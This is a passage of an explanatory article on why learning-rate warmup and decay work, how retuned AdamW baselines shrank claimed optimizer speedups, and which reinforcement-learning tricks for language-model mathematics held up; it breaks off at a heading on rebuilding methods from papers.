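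This cannot be the whole explanation, because warmup is also used with optimizers that keep no average of squared gradients. Early users of warmup trained ResNets using gradient descent with momentum. Lion, a newer optimizer, uses only the sign of an averaged gradient, yet Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Warm-Up Come From?*, found that language models trained with it diverged when the warmup was too short.

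Another explanation for warmup is that small early steps reduce sharpness, which makes larger steps stable later. The largest stable learning rate is roughly 2 divided by the sharpness, so a network that starts with a sharpness of 1,000 is limited to a rate of about 0.002. If small steps bring it to a region with a sharpness of 100, the limit rises to about 0.02. Justin Gilmer and colleagues, and later Dayal Kalra and Maissam Barkeshli, observed that sharpness falls during warmup.

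In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) looked at this more closely by training a language model with 70 million parameters without warmup, at several constant learning rates and from two kinds of random starting values. The sharpness fell, then rose, then levelled off. The fall ended at about the same loss whatever the learning rate or starting values, when about 20% of the total reduction in loss had happened. The initial sharpness was higher when the starting values were scaled according to the network's depth, as is common in transformers. Alimisis and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why transformers need warmup.

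Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described the later rise and levelling off in 2021. In gradient descent at a constant learning rate r, the sharpness tends to climb until it reaches about 2/r and then fluctuates around that value. At a rate of 0.01, for example, it hovers near 200. Researchers call this the edge of stability. On a fixed quadratic, training at such a rate would be on the verge of diverging, but a network can keep improving. Because the learning rate helps determine the sharpness that limits it, an engineer cannot measure the sharpness once and choose a safe rate for the whole run.

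Some researchers attribute the need for warmup to the size of the early updates. Akhilesh Gotmare and colleagues found in 2018 that warmup works by limiting changes to the weights in the deeper layers. Atli Kosson and colleagues tested a similar idea directly in 2024 by capping the size of the updates. According to Alimisis and colleagues, the cap only partly reduced the need for warmup. Capping the updates is more informative than observing warmup because it changes the supposed cause, and the result suggests that update size matters but is not the only factor. Ruibin Xiong and colleagues attributed the need for warmup in transformers mainly to the position of layer normalization.

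These explanations overlap, because an update is too large only relative to the curvature, and unreliable averages in Adam can make an update too large. They may partly describe the same failure, so evidence for one doesn't necessarily count against the others.

### Warmup as a consequence of falling curvature

In 2025 two groups independently turned the sharpness explanation into a theory. Alimisis and colleagues assumed that

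sharpness ≤ H₀ + H₁ × (loss − lowest possible loss)

where H₀ and H₁ are constants. A high loss then permits high curvature, and the guaranteed curvature falls as the loss falls. Their analysis prescribes a learning rate of

1 / (10H₀ + 20H₁ × (loss − lowest possible loss))

With made-up constants of H₀ = 1 and H₁ = 10, the rate is 0.0005 when the loss is 10 above the minimum, 0.005 when it is 1 above, and 0.03 when it is 0.1 above. The learning rate therefore rises automatically as the loss falls. A constant rate would have to stay low enough throughout training to handle the worst curvature at the start. Alimisis and colleagues proved that the rising rate needs fewer steps than a constant one when the initial loss is large, if the loss is also shaped roughly like a convex bowl. Without that condition, they could show only a modest improvement.

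They proved that the assumption holds for some simple networks with restricted weights. The simplest is the product ab that Saxe and colleagues analysed. With a target strength of 1, a loss of (1 − ab)², and equal starting values near zero, the largest curvature begins near 2, falls to 1 when ab reaches one half, and rises to 4 at the solution. This reproduces the fall and the rise, but it doesn't justify warmup, because the limit on the learning rate is lowest at the end. The argument for warmup applies only to a network whose initial sharpness is high compared with what follows.

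To test the assumption on real networks, Alimisis and colleagues trained language models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters at a very low constant learning rate. Their estimate of the curvature fell roughly linearly with the loss. Two image classifiers showed a similar pattern with more scatter. The estimate is noisy because it divides the change in the gradient between two steps by the distance moved, but takes the two gradients from different batches. Part of the change therefore comes from the difference between batches, and dividing by a tiny distance magnifies it.

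They then trained the three language models with an ordinary learning rate, dividing it by loss/C whenever the loss was above a threshold C. This matched tuned linear warmup, and both were better than no warmup. A model that gives equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, so with C = 4 training begins at 37% of the peak rate rather than at zero, as in linear warmup. Someone still has to tune C, which replaces the warmup length.

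Liu and colleagues assumed, more generally, that the curvature is limited by a power of the remaining loss. They also proved the stronger result that, for some functions, gradient descent is far faster with warmup than with any schedule that never raises the learning rate, including schedules that start low or decay. In their extreme cases, the advantage grows in proportion to the number of steps.

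The effect was much smaller in their experiment on a real network. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 six times with each schedule. The average accuracy was 85.89% with their theoretical warmup, 85.77% with linear warmup and 85.62% without warmup. The largest difference, 0.27 percentage points, is only slightly more than the typical variation between runs. But all three schedules had the same peak learning rate. If the main benefit of warmup is allowing a higher peak, this experiment could not have detected it.

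Riabinin and colleagues extended the approach to Lion and Muon, optimizers whose steps have a length set by the learning rate, not by the size of the gradient. They objected that the straight-line relation holds only in the earliest part of training. Over the whole run, they found that a parabola fitted better. With constants of 1 and no linear term, their prescribed rate is

gap / (1 + gap²)

where the gap is the distance between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. The rate is 0.1 at a gap of 10, rises to 0.5 at a gap of 1, and falls back to 0.1 at a gap of 0.1. Warmup and decay thus come out of the same formula. The rate must eventually fall because steps of constant length would keep overshooting the minimum.

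The proof assumes star-convexity, which means that along a straight line from any point to the best solution, the loss never rises above the line joining the two endpoints. The formula also requires a guess at the lowest achievable loss, but the guess need not be precise. For a model with 124 million parameters, any value from 3 to 4 beat the best manually chosen warmup, while 0 and values of 5 or more did worse. In language models with 124 and 210 million parameters, the automatic warmup matched or beat the best manual length for each of three optimizers. Riabinin and colleagues used the formula only for warmup, then switched to an ordinary decay because the formula gave tiny rates late in training and the parabola no longer fitted there. Their experiments therefore support the derived warmup but do not test the derived decay.

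### How long should warmup last?

*Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) gives a reason for warmup that applies even if the curvature never changes, as long as two directions have different curvatures.

Suppose the loss has curvature 1 in a steep direction and 0.01 in a shallow one, and the peak learning rate is 1.99. This rate is just below the stability limit for the steep direction, so each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost as far away on the other side. After ten steps at the peak rate, 90% of the error in that direction remains. If the rate instead rises to the peak over those ten steps, it passes through values near 1, which remove nearly all the error in the steep direction, and less than 0.001% remains. Progress in the shallow direction is slower, with 90% of the error remaining instead of the 82% left by a constant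 peak rate. Over a long run, this small delay matters less than the steep-direction error, which the peak rate reduces very slowly.

According to this model, a longer run at a high peak rate should have a longer warmup. Topollai and Choromanska tested this on language models with 60, 100 and 350 million parameters, using a constant rate after warmup. At low peak rates, a short warmup was enough. At high peak rates, the best warmup was longer for longer runs. In some pairs of runs, the one with the longer warmup was behind when both warmups had finished but ahead later, so the longer warmup did more than prevent a crash.

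The best 128,000-step runs spent 23%, 39% and 31% of training on warmup, far more than the usual 1–5%. When Topollai and Choromanska capped the warmup at 1,000 steps, high learning rates that had been among the best performed poorly or failed. An engineer who copies a short warmup and tunes only the learning rate may settle on a lower rate than necessary and miss the better combination of a higher rate and a longer warmup.

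They also fitted a formula to the first 32,000 steps and used it to choose warmup lengths for runs of 50,000 to 128,000 steps. On average, these lengths gave a loss 0.0016 above that of the best length tested, compared with 0.0138 for a fixed warmup of about 1,000 steps and 0.0126 for a warmup of about 10% of the run. The differences are small and come from small models, but the formula was fitted without data from the longer runs.

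The theory of Alimisis and colleagues requires the curvature to fall as the loss falls, while the model of Topollai and Choromanska requires no change in curvature. Both lead to schedules that work in practice, so the success of a warmup schedule is weak evidence about which mechanism is responsible. Both mechanisms may also operate in the same network.

### Why the loss drops at the end

Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling*, found that the theory of convex functions explains learning-rate decay unexpectedly well. A function is convex if a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Neural network losses are not convex, so the theory shouldn't apply to them.

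The functions in this theory may also have kinks. For example, the absolute value |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 right up to its minimum, so gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 ends up jumping back and forth across zero in steps of 0.1. It can get closer only if the rate falls. Gradient noise has a similar effect, but the jumping happens even without it.

Schaipp and colleagues started from a 2023 result by Aaron Defazio and colleagues that limits how far the last step of training can be from the best loss. For a constant, well-chosen learning rate, the limit is

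(D × G / √T) × √(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(T − 1))

where D is the initial distance from the solution and G is the largest typical length of a gradient. The series grows like the logarithm of T. At 50,000 steps, the second square root is about 3.5. Evaluating the general formula for WSD with a decay over the last 20% of training gives about 2.2 in its place, and a straight-line decay over the whole run gives 2.0. Decaying for the last fifth of the run therefore brings about nine tenths of the possible improvement, which would explain why WSD can keep the rate high for so long and lose little.

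The limit, plotted over the course of training, looks very much like the loss of a real language model with 210 million parameters, including the sudden drop when the decay begins. It also correctly implies that the best peak rate for cosine is about twice that for WSD, and that the best rate falls in proportion to 1/√T. People had already observed both in experiments, so these agreements could be luck or the result of choosing a convenient theory.

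Schaipp and colleagues therefore used the theory to choose new learning rates without tuning them. They started with a rate that suited runs of 50,000 steps and asked how to extend training. Under the theory, the rate should be cut to 52.5% of its original value for 100,000 steps and to 37.5% for 200,000. In models with 124 and 210 million parameters, this lowered the final loss by roughly 0.01 compared with keeping the rate unchanged. The gain is small, but matching it would have taken 6–7% more training. In another test, the theory predicted that the learning rate should double when the decay covers the whole run instead of 20% of it. The best rates in experiments agreed almost perfectly with this prediction, and the final loss fell from 2.966 to 2.954.

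This is a rationale in Rahimi's sense, although it rests on false assumptions, like the early theories of light. It assumes convexity and plain gradient descent, while the language models used AdamW, and it leaves out warmup. Schaipp and colleagues say they cannot explain why a convex theory fits these networks so well. They did find that one assumption matters, because the drop is clear only if the gradients do not shrink towards zero during training.

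### When should the decay begin?

If the learning rate can be tuned freely, the convex theory favours decaying it in a straight line from the first step. Yet many teams keep the rate constant for 80% of training or more. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* that the right choice depends on how difficult the task is.

They measure progress by the sum of all learning rates so far, which they call intrinsic time. The expected loss has two parts:

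loss ≈ error not yet learned + sum over past steps of (learning rate² × share of its noise that remains)

The first part shrinks as intrinsic time passes. In the second part, each step adds noise in proportion to the square of its learning rate, and later steps gradually erase that noise. Lowering the learning rate reduces the new noise but also slows learning and the erasing of old noise.

Li and colleagues calculated the best schedule for kernel regression, a type of kernel machine. On an easy task, learning finishes quickly and noise is the main problem, so the rate should fall from the start. On a hard task, slow learning is the main problem, and the best peak rate would exceed the stability limit. The rate then has to stay at the limit for most of the run and decay only at the end, as it does in WSD. The share of training spent on decay should also shrink as runs get longer. For one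 choice of constants in their formula, making a run 100 times as long should cut that share by more than half.

This fits the convex theory better than it seems to, because the long constant phase appears only when the stability limit rules out a higher rate. Schaipp and colleagues likewise found that a short decay can be best when the learning rate is fixed in advance instead of tuned.

Li and colleagues checked the prediction on small neural networks. They trained a ResNet to sort photographs into 100 classes and, separately, to tell animals from everything else in the same photographs. With the same peak rate, the harder task went best when the decay took up 40% of the time after warmup, and the easier task when it took up all of it. In a separate curve-fitting experiment, the best decay lasted half the run for a jagged target and the whole run for a smooth one. The direction of the effect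 matches the theory in both cases. But the ResNet runs lasted only five passes through the data, with three runs per setting, so a language model developer can't use them to decide when to start the decay.

### The shape of the cooldown

Many researchers call the final decay in WSD the cooldown. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, studied how its shape affects the result. They trained one language model with 210 million parameters for 26,400 steps, then ran cooldowns of 6,600 steps with different shapes. They repeated each cooldown with nine orderings of the same data.

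To compare the shapes, they averaged the weights of the nine finished models. They measured bias by comparing the averaged model's loss with that of a reference model trained for longer, and variance by how much worse the nine models did, on average, than the averaged model. Shapes that kept the learning rate high for longer had low bias and high variance, because the models explored more but ended up further apart. Shapes that lowered it quickly had high bias and low variance.

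The best shapes, such as 1 − √p, struck a balance. Here p is the fraction of the cooldown completed, so the learning rate is down to 29% of its starting value at the halfway point. People had adopted this square-root shape because it did well in experiments. Dremov and colleagues found that an immediate drop to 70%, followed by a straight line to zero, did as well or slightly better. So the square root matters only because it lowers the rate at a suitable speed.

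The cooldown's shape also matters no more than some settings that people rarely change. AdamW's β₁ and β₂, which control its running averages, were 0.9 and 0.95 in this model. When Dremov and colleagues raised them to about 0.97 and 0.985 for the cooldown, the worst shape did about as well as the best shape had with the usual values. Comparing shapes at a single setting of AdamW can therefore mislead us about how much the shape matters. Comparisons between optimizers can also mislead if they stop before the cooldown, since the ranking may reverse during it.

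Dremov and colleagues also looked for evidence of a "river valley", a picture of the loss that Kaiyue Wen and colleagues proposed in 2024. The valley has steep sides and a floor that slopes gently downstream. At a high learning rate, training bounces between the sides while it moves downstream. During the cooldown, it sinks to the floor. This matches the noisy quadratic, where the steep direction has reached its noise floor while the shallow one is still improving.

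Their plots show a valley at the start of the cooldown. One axis runs from the model before the cooldown to the finished model, so the loss is bound to be lower at the far end. The steep sides along the other axis are better evidence of a valley, but two axes show very little of a space with 210 million dimensions. The sudden drop in loss doesn't prove there is a valley either, since Schaipp and colleagues reproduced it with a simple convex function of two variables.

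### Theory and habit

The theory behind decaying the learning rate came before the modern habit of doing it. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro showed that a noisy search can converge if the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The first condition ensures that training can cover any distance, and the second ensures that the effect of the noise fades. A rate proportional to 1/t, where t is the step number, satisfies both conditions, while a rate proportional to 1/√t narrowly fails the second.

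This result explained why the rate should fall, but it applies to runs that never end, so it was little help to someone with a budget of 100,000 steps. Practitioners found by experiment that the schedule should stretch or shrink with the length of the run, as cosine and WSD do. Li and colleagues have since proved that, in their model, any falling schedule that doesn't depend on the length of the run, including the inverse square root schedule from the first transformer paper, is slower than the best schedule, even with the best peak rate.

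People used warmup for about nine years before the 2025 theories derived it from an assumption about curvature. Those theories, the measurements of sharpness and the experiments with capped updates make a good case that a high learning rate is harmful at the start because the network cannot yet tolerate it, but they don't yet show which mechanism matters most in a large model.

Chollet's complaint was fair in 2018 but is now only partly true. Engineers can give a tested reason for lowering the learning rate at the end of training and predict how to adjust it for longer runs. Other work offers rules for transferring learning rates from narrow networks to wide ones. Engineers still choose the length of warmup and the exact shape of the cooldown mostly by trial and error or by copying. The experiments behind the new theories used language models with at most 410 million parameters, and none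 of the theories covers a complete run with AdamW from warmup to cooldown.

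## What happens when inherited settings are checked?

A team that copies its warmup length and AdamW settings from an earlier project saves days of searching, and its model will usually train. If the settings are poor, the team may never find out, because the only sign is a loss slightly higher than it could have been. Copying settings does more harm in research papers, where poor settings for an old method make a new one look better by comparison.

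### How a copied setting creates a false advance

Researchers normally test a new method against a baseline, the existing method they hope to replace. Suppose a team invents an optimizer and spends months trying out learning rates, batch sizes and warmup lengths for it, but takes the baseline's settings from a well-known paper. The scores below are invented.

| | Settings copied from an old paper | Settings tuned for this method |
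|---|---|---|
| Existing method | 70 | 76 |
| New method | 69 | 77 |

The team compares 77 with 70 and reports a gain of 7 points. With equal tuning, the gain would be 1 point. This can happen even when everyone is honest. Anyone who runs the copied settings will get 70 again, so repeating the experiment does not reveal the mistake.

Using the old settings for both methods would not solve the problem, because the team would then compare 69 with 70 and discard a method that is slightly better.

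Luck can widen the gap further. Suppose the settings make no difference, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of 20 runs will be about 1.9 points above the average. A team that tries 20 settings for its own method and one for the baseline can therefore expect a lead of nearly 2 points, even if the methods are equally good.

### Earlier re-evaluations

In 2018, the year after Rahimi's talk, D. Sculley, Rahimi and two colleagues argued that machine learning papers were expected to beat earlier results, and that careful experiments counted for less. They recommended tuning every method in a comparison, including the baselines, and publishing the tuning results.

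Other researchers had already begun to retune old methods. In 2017 Gábor Melis and colleagues retuned the LSTM, a type of language network from the 1990s. It reached a perplexity of 58.3 on a standard text, compared with 62.4 for a newer design found by computer search. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Mario Lucic and colleagues compared seven versions of the GAN, a method for generating images, and found that none consistently beat the 2014 version.

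In 2020 Kevin Musgrave and colleagues ran a fair comparison of methods for metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but the gains were marginal in their comparison. In 2021 Sharan Narang and colleagues tested many proposed changes to the transformer, starting from a model with 223 million parameters, and most of the changes made no meaningful difference. In the same year, Zachary Nado and colleagues showed that ordinary optimizers could match those designed for very large batches, even with 32,768 examples per batch.

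### Retuning AdamW

The most thorough recent check of this kind concerns AdamW, the usual optimizer for language models. Many papers had claimed that a new optimizer could match AdamW's loss with half as much training. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives after tuning each separately.

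They trained models with about 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion parameters, and varied the amount of data from 1 to 8 times the "Chinchilla" amount. The Chinchilla amount is about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. For the model with 520 million parameters, the range was roughly 10 to 85 billion tokens.

In the first of three tuning stages, the researchers started near the settings from the paper that introduced each optimizer. They changed one hyperparameter at a time, trying every value on a grid and keeping a new value if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change met that threshold. For AdamW, the hyperparameters included the learning rate, warmup, batch size, β₁, β₂ and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. They ran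 this stage for six combinations of model size and data.

The full search took too much compute for larger runs, so in the second stage the researchers retuned only the settings whose best values had changed with model size or data. These were learning rate, warmup, weight decay and batch size for AdamW, and only learning rate for Muon. In the third stage, they fitted formulas to the best values from twelve combinations of model size and data, then used the formulas to choose settings for the largest model. The formulas worked well, since a full search for AdamW at that size lowered the loss by at most 0.003.

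Changing one setting at a time can miss values that help only in combination, such as the higher peak learning rate and longer warmup that Topollai and Choromanska found. Even so, few earlier optimizer papers had tuned AdamW this much.

#### One copied learning rate

Several of those papers had taken their AdamW settings from OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, including a peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues retuned only the peak learning rate for a model with about 100 million parameters, and AdamW became up to twice as fast. Many papers had credited a new optimizer with a speedup of that size. The tuned AdamW runs for models with 130 and 300 million parameters typically used learning rates of 0.004 to 0.008, about 7 to 13 times the GPT-3 value.

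Other settings also mattered. For a model with 300 million parameters, doubling the warmup to 2,000 steps and halving the batch size lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. Switching to a fully tuned Muon lowered it further, to 3.224. Changing two ordinary settings therefore lowered the loss almost as much as changing the optimizer did.

The best learning rate for AdamW depends on the size of the model. In that search, 0.008 was the best choice for 300 million parameters. With 1.2 billion parameters, the same rate gave a loss of 7.347, which means training had failed, while 0.002 gave 2.905. An engineer who copied the improved setting to a larger model would do far worse than one who kept the old setting.

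#### The gain that remained

To measure speedup, the researchers estimated how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss as the other optimizer. For models with 520 million parameters trained on about 10 billion tokens, the loss was 3.110 with AdamW and 3.073 with Muon. Judging by its losses in longer runs, AdamW would have needed about 13 billion tokens to reach 3.073, so Muon was about 1.3 times as fast.

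No optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as the tuned AdamW. The fastest ones, including Muon, Soap and Kron, all treat a layer's weights as a matrix. AdamW handles each weight separately, whereas Muon changes the whole update so that weak directions move about as far as strong ones. This should help with badly conditioned problems like the one in Rahimi's talk.

The advantage shrank as models grew. The losses below come from runs with 8 times the Chinchilla amount of data.

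| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 3.262 | 3.240 | 0.022 |
| 300 million | 3.043 | 3.032 | 0.011 |
| 520 million | 2.913 | 2.900 | 0.013 |
| 1.2 billion | 2.752 | 2.748 | 0.004 |

The speedup fell from about 1.4 times for the smallest model to 1.1 times for the largest. At 1.2 billion parameters, the lower loss no longer led to better answers. AdamW averaged 67.15% on ten tests of language and reasoning, and Muon averaged 66.98%.

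Wen and colleagues also fitted a formula to each optimizer's losses and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. This prediction is weak because the two predicted losses differ by only about 0.002, which is less than the typical error of either formula on the data used to fit it. The trend in the table is better evidence, but it covers only a tenfold range of model sizes, and today's leading models are far larger.

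#### Where the larger claims came from

The claims of a twofold speedup had several causes. The inventors of Sophia, an optimizer from 2023, tuned AdamW's learning rate and found that a low one worked best. But their program did not fully shuffle the training data, and Wen and colleagues found that this made higher rates unstable. The rate they chose was therefore too low for a program that shuffles properly. In the new tests, Sophia gave no significant speedup for models with fewer than half a billion parameters.

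The MARS paper used a similar AdamW baseline and also claimed a twofold speedup, but its first version reported that AdamW did much better with a learning rate of 0.003. The Soap paper, by contrast, tuned its baseline separately and claimed a speedup of 1.4 times. In the new tests, the speedup was 1.2 to 1.3 times for the models with 300 and 520 million parameters, so the paper's estimate held up much better than most.

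Estimates of Muon's speedup over AdamW varied with the baseline. Muon was 1.3 times as fast in a public contest to train a small model quickly. The developers of the Kimi models later reported a factor of 2, but they ran AdamW at a learning rate of only 0.0008 to 0.0009. Researchers at Essential AI found a factor of 1.1 to 1.2.

Some comparisons also stopped before the learning rate had fully decayed, a mistake that Dremov and colleagues warned against as well.

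Using the same settings for every optimizer would not have solved the problem. The best weight decay was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, even though the two optimizers are fairly similar. In one large comparison, using twice the best learning rate was enough to eliminate Soap's advantage over MARS.

### A second benchmark with different winners

Another group ran a similar study at the same time and ranked the optimizers differently. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained about 2,900 models, using roughly 30,000 GPU hours. In their largest comparison, with 720 million parameters, MARS and AdEMAMix clearly outperformed the other optimizers, including Muon. AdEMAMix is a version of AdamW that also keeps a much longer running average of past gradients.

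Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most extensive tuning with batches of about 16,000 and 131,000 tokens, while Wen and colleagues used batches of at least 400,000. MARS and AdEMAMix reduce the gradient noise that comes with small batches, so they should have an advantage when batches are small, and Muon should catch up when batches are large.

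This explanation fits MARS poorly. Semenov and colleagues found that MARS did badly with their smallest batches and improved as the batches grew, ranking second only with batches of 262,000 tokens or more. In their runs with 720 million parameters, which used batches of about a million tokens, MARS still beat Muon.

For those larger runs, differences in tuning are a more plausible cause. Semenov and colleagues used learning rates of 0.001 to 0.002, some carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues generally found 0.004 to 0.008 best at 520 million parameters. They also tuned a separate rate for the parameters that Muon leaves to AdamW, which improved Muon's results. AdEMAMix was not among their eleven optimizers, so their study does not contradict its first place. Settling the matter would require repeating one group's comparison with the other's batch sizes and learning rates.

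Two careful benchmarks can rank different optimizers first because they use different tuning procedures. Their results agree on much else, including the need for some weight decay and a very low learning rate at the end of training.

#### Defaults in shared code

Semenov and colleagues also showed how a popular program's defaults can influence a result. Soap's inventors had used a program whose defaults many researchers share, and found that Soap beat AdamW. Semenov and colleagues trained a model with 583 million parameters under similar conditions, but lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak instead of 10%, raised the weight decay to 0.1, and removed an extra term from the loss. With these three changes to the defaults, AdamW did better than Soap.

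Soap's inventors had tuned their baseline more carefully than most, but they were still misled by settings they had not tuned. Soap did beat AdamW in several of the shorter runs in the same benchmark, so the reversal does not show that it is useless.

The 10% floor was a poor default in general. In models with 210 million parameters, every lower final learning rate that Semenov and colleagues tried did better. The best value was 1% of the peak for the cosine and WSD schedules, and 0.1% for linear decay.

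Many teams set AdamW's β₂ to 0.95, but 0.999 gave better results when Semenov and colleagues trained a small model on 16.8 billion tokens. Wen and colleagues also found that a higher value, 0.98, worked best in their search at 1.2 billion parameters, though 0.95 increased the loss by only 0.004.

### Tricks for reinforcement learning

The same problem soon appeared in a newer area, the use of reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, which many groups have taken up since early 2025. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the words in correct answers more likely. Researchers have proposed dozens of additions, often called tricks, to this procedure.

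#### Did the new methods beat the starting model?

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many of these methods under the same conditions. A common test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest with 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. A model's score also depends on its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word. Changing the temperature alone moved some scores by up to 15 points. A baseline score measured at a poor temperature can therefore make a new training method look effective.

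The researchers chose good settings for each model and averaged ten runs. They started with R1-Distill, a small model with 1.5 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's answers. It scored 28.7% on the 2024 AIME. OpenRS's developers had reported that their method gained 10 to 15 points on several tests, but its three versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, and none of the gains was statistically significant. Several other methods did no better.

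One method, DeepScaleR, still showed a clear improvement when checked. It scored 37.0%, and it also raised the score on the 2025 contest from 22.3% to 30.3%. Reinforcement learning worked better on models without such earlier training in reasoning. For example, the Oat-Zero method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on a set of 500 problems from 64.3% to 79.4%. That is a large gain, though the model's developers had reached 82.9% with their own instruction-tuned version.

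#### Testing one trick at a time

These results don't show which parts of a successful method matter. To find out, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, added tricks one at a time to the same basic procedure. They used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, each in a base version that had only been pretrained and an aligned version that had also been trained to reason and follow instructions.

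Some of the tricks concern the advantage, a number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each answer. In GRPO, a widely used method, it is

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

where the mean and standard deviation cover the answers to one problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. If four of eight answers are correct, each answer has an advantage of 1 or −1. If seven are correct, the standard deviation is only 0.33, and the single wrong answer has an advantage of −2.6. Very easy problems can therefore cause large updates. When Liu and colleagues stopped dividing by the standard deviation, training on easy problems became more stable, and training on hard ones hardly changed.

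Most of the other tricks also helped only under certain conditions.

| Trick | Where it helped | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Letting a word's probability rise by 28% instead of 20% before a limit applies ("clip higher") | Aligned models | Base models, where it made little difference or did harm |
| Giving every word equal weight, so that long answers count for more | Base models | Aligned models, which mostly did better when every answer had equal weight |
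| Ignoring answers that exceed the length limit | With a limit of 8,000 tokens | With a limit of 20,000 tokens, where the benefit was small |

Most researchers copy their value for "clip higher", 28%, from the paper that introduced the trick. That value worked best for the aligned model with 8 billion parameters, but the aligned model with 4 billion did best at 32%, the highest value tested.

Two changes held up well for base models. The first gives every word equal weight. The second subtracts the mean score for a problem from the score of each answer to it, then divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. Liu and colleagues combined the two and beat both GRPO and DAPO, a method with five such additions. The comparison probably favours their combination, because they chose its parts using the same six mathematics tests. All the models were from the Qwen family, so the findings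 may not apply to others.

#### A plain baseline

He, Qu and colleagues (2025), by contrast, left out almost all the usual tricks in *JustRL*. They reviewed nine earlier methods for small models and found that nearly all combined several tricks, such as training in stages or adjusting settings during the run. He, Qu and colleagues trained R1-Distill in a single stage with a constant learning rate. The one trick they kept was "clip higher", which fits the finding that it helps models already trained in reasoning.

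The model averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics tests. ProRL-V2, which used nine training stages, averaged 53.1%. A second, stronger starting model trained with the same settings averaged 64.3%, against 63.8% for a more complicated method. Both leads are small, but they show that this level of performance did not require the extra stages and adjustments.

The developers estimated that their approach used half as much computation as ProRL-V2. The estimate assumes ProRL-V2 discarded half of its generated examples before training. If it discarded none, the two used about the same amount.

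Next, He and colleagues added two common tricks to their own recipe. The plain version reached about 55% on the 2024 AIME. With a penalty for very long answers, the score levelled off at 50%. When they also switched to a more lenient checker, which rejects fewer correct answers, it levelled off at 45%. In both cases the model's choice of words became much less varied, so it probably stopped looking for other approaches too early. The researchers could only guess why a more accurate checker lowered the score, and they never tested it without the length penalty.

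Both tricks came from methods that had produced good results, so they may work well there. The experiment shows that a trick can do harm in a new recipe, but it covers only two tricks, and only small models solving mathematics problems.

Tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues suggested that most reinforcement learning added little to R1-Distill. But much longer training with the plain recipe raised the model's 2024 AIME score from about 30% to 53%, far more than chance variation could explain. A method called BroRL reached 57.5% with nearly five times as much computing as the plain recipe, so additional effort can still bring gains.

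### Settings and methods that held up

Some inherited settings are reasonable. A weight decay of 0.1 is a common default, and Semenov and colleagues found that it worked best for most optimizers in long runs, though 0.5 was better in short ones. In AdamW runs with 1.2 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.946 without weight decay, 2.916 with a value of 0.1 and 2.905 with 0.2. The default gave about three quarters of the improvement that 0.2 did.

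The cosine schedule also did well. In the benchmark by Semenov and colleagues, it was the best choice for most optimizers, although Muon did better with WSD. The difference between the two schedules generally amounted to less than 5% of the computation. For most optimizers, a learning rate chosen in a short run still worked in a run eight times as long. A warmup of about 2,000 steps was reasonable for AdamW, but Lion, Signum and some others needed more, and Lion beat the AdamW baseline when given a longer warmup.

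Some new methods have also lasted. Muon was faster than a carefully tuned AdamW at every size that Wen and colleagues tested, and the Chinese company Moonshot used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, a large language model released in 2025. A speedup of 1.1 times would reduce the data needed to reach a given loss by about 9%, a substantial saving in a large training run. Moonshot's use of the variant does not show how much it helped Kimi K2, because measuring that would require training the same model again with a well-tuned AdamW.

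## Are results reproducible, and does that amount to understanding?

A comparison can be repeatable and still mislead, because a badly tuned baseline gives much the same score every time somebody runs it. Whether others can reproduce a result is therefore a different question from whether anyone knows why the method works. Hutson distinguished both from the "black box" problem of explaining a single decision. For example, other laboratories may fail to reproduce the published accuracy of a network that sorts medical scans, and a doctor may be unable to find out why it flagged one patient. Rahimi's complaint was about a third kind of problem, such as the engineers being unable to say why the network trains well only with a certain type of layer.

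Press coverage often mixed these up. Synced presented the 2017 talk as a warning about black boxes. Rahimi's remark that the "entire field has become a black box", which Quartz repeated in *Google's engineers say that "magic spells" are ruining AI research*, probably added to the confusion. In the talk, Rahimi said that the field had achieved reproducibility. But two months later, Hutson (2018), in *Artificial intelligence faces reproducibility crisis*, reported that unpublished code and sensitivity to training conditions made many key results hard to replicate.

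People disagree about whether results are reproducible partly because "reproducible" has two meanings. It can mean that rerunning the original code on the original data gives the same results, or that new code written from the paper alone does. Rerunning the code shows that the files are complete and produce the reported numbers, while getting the same results with new code shows that the paper describes everything that matters.

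### Rebuilding methods from the paper alone

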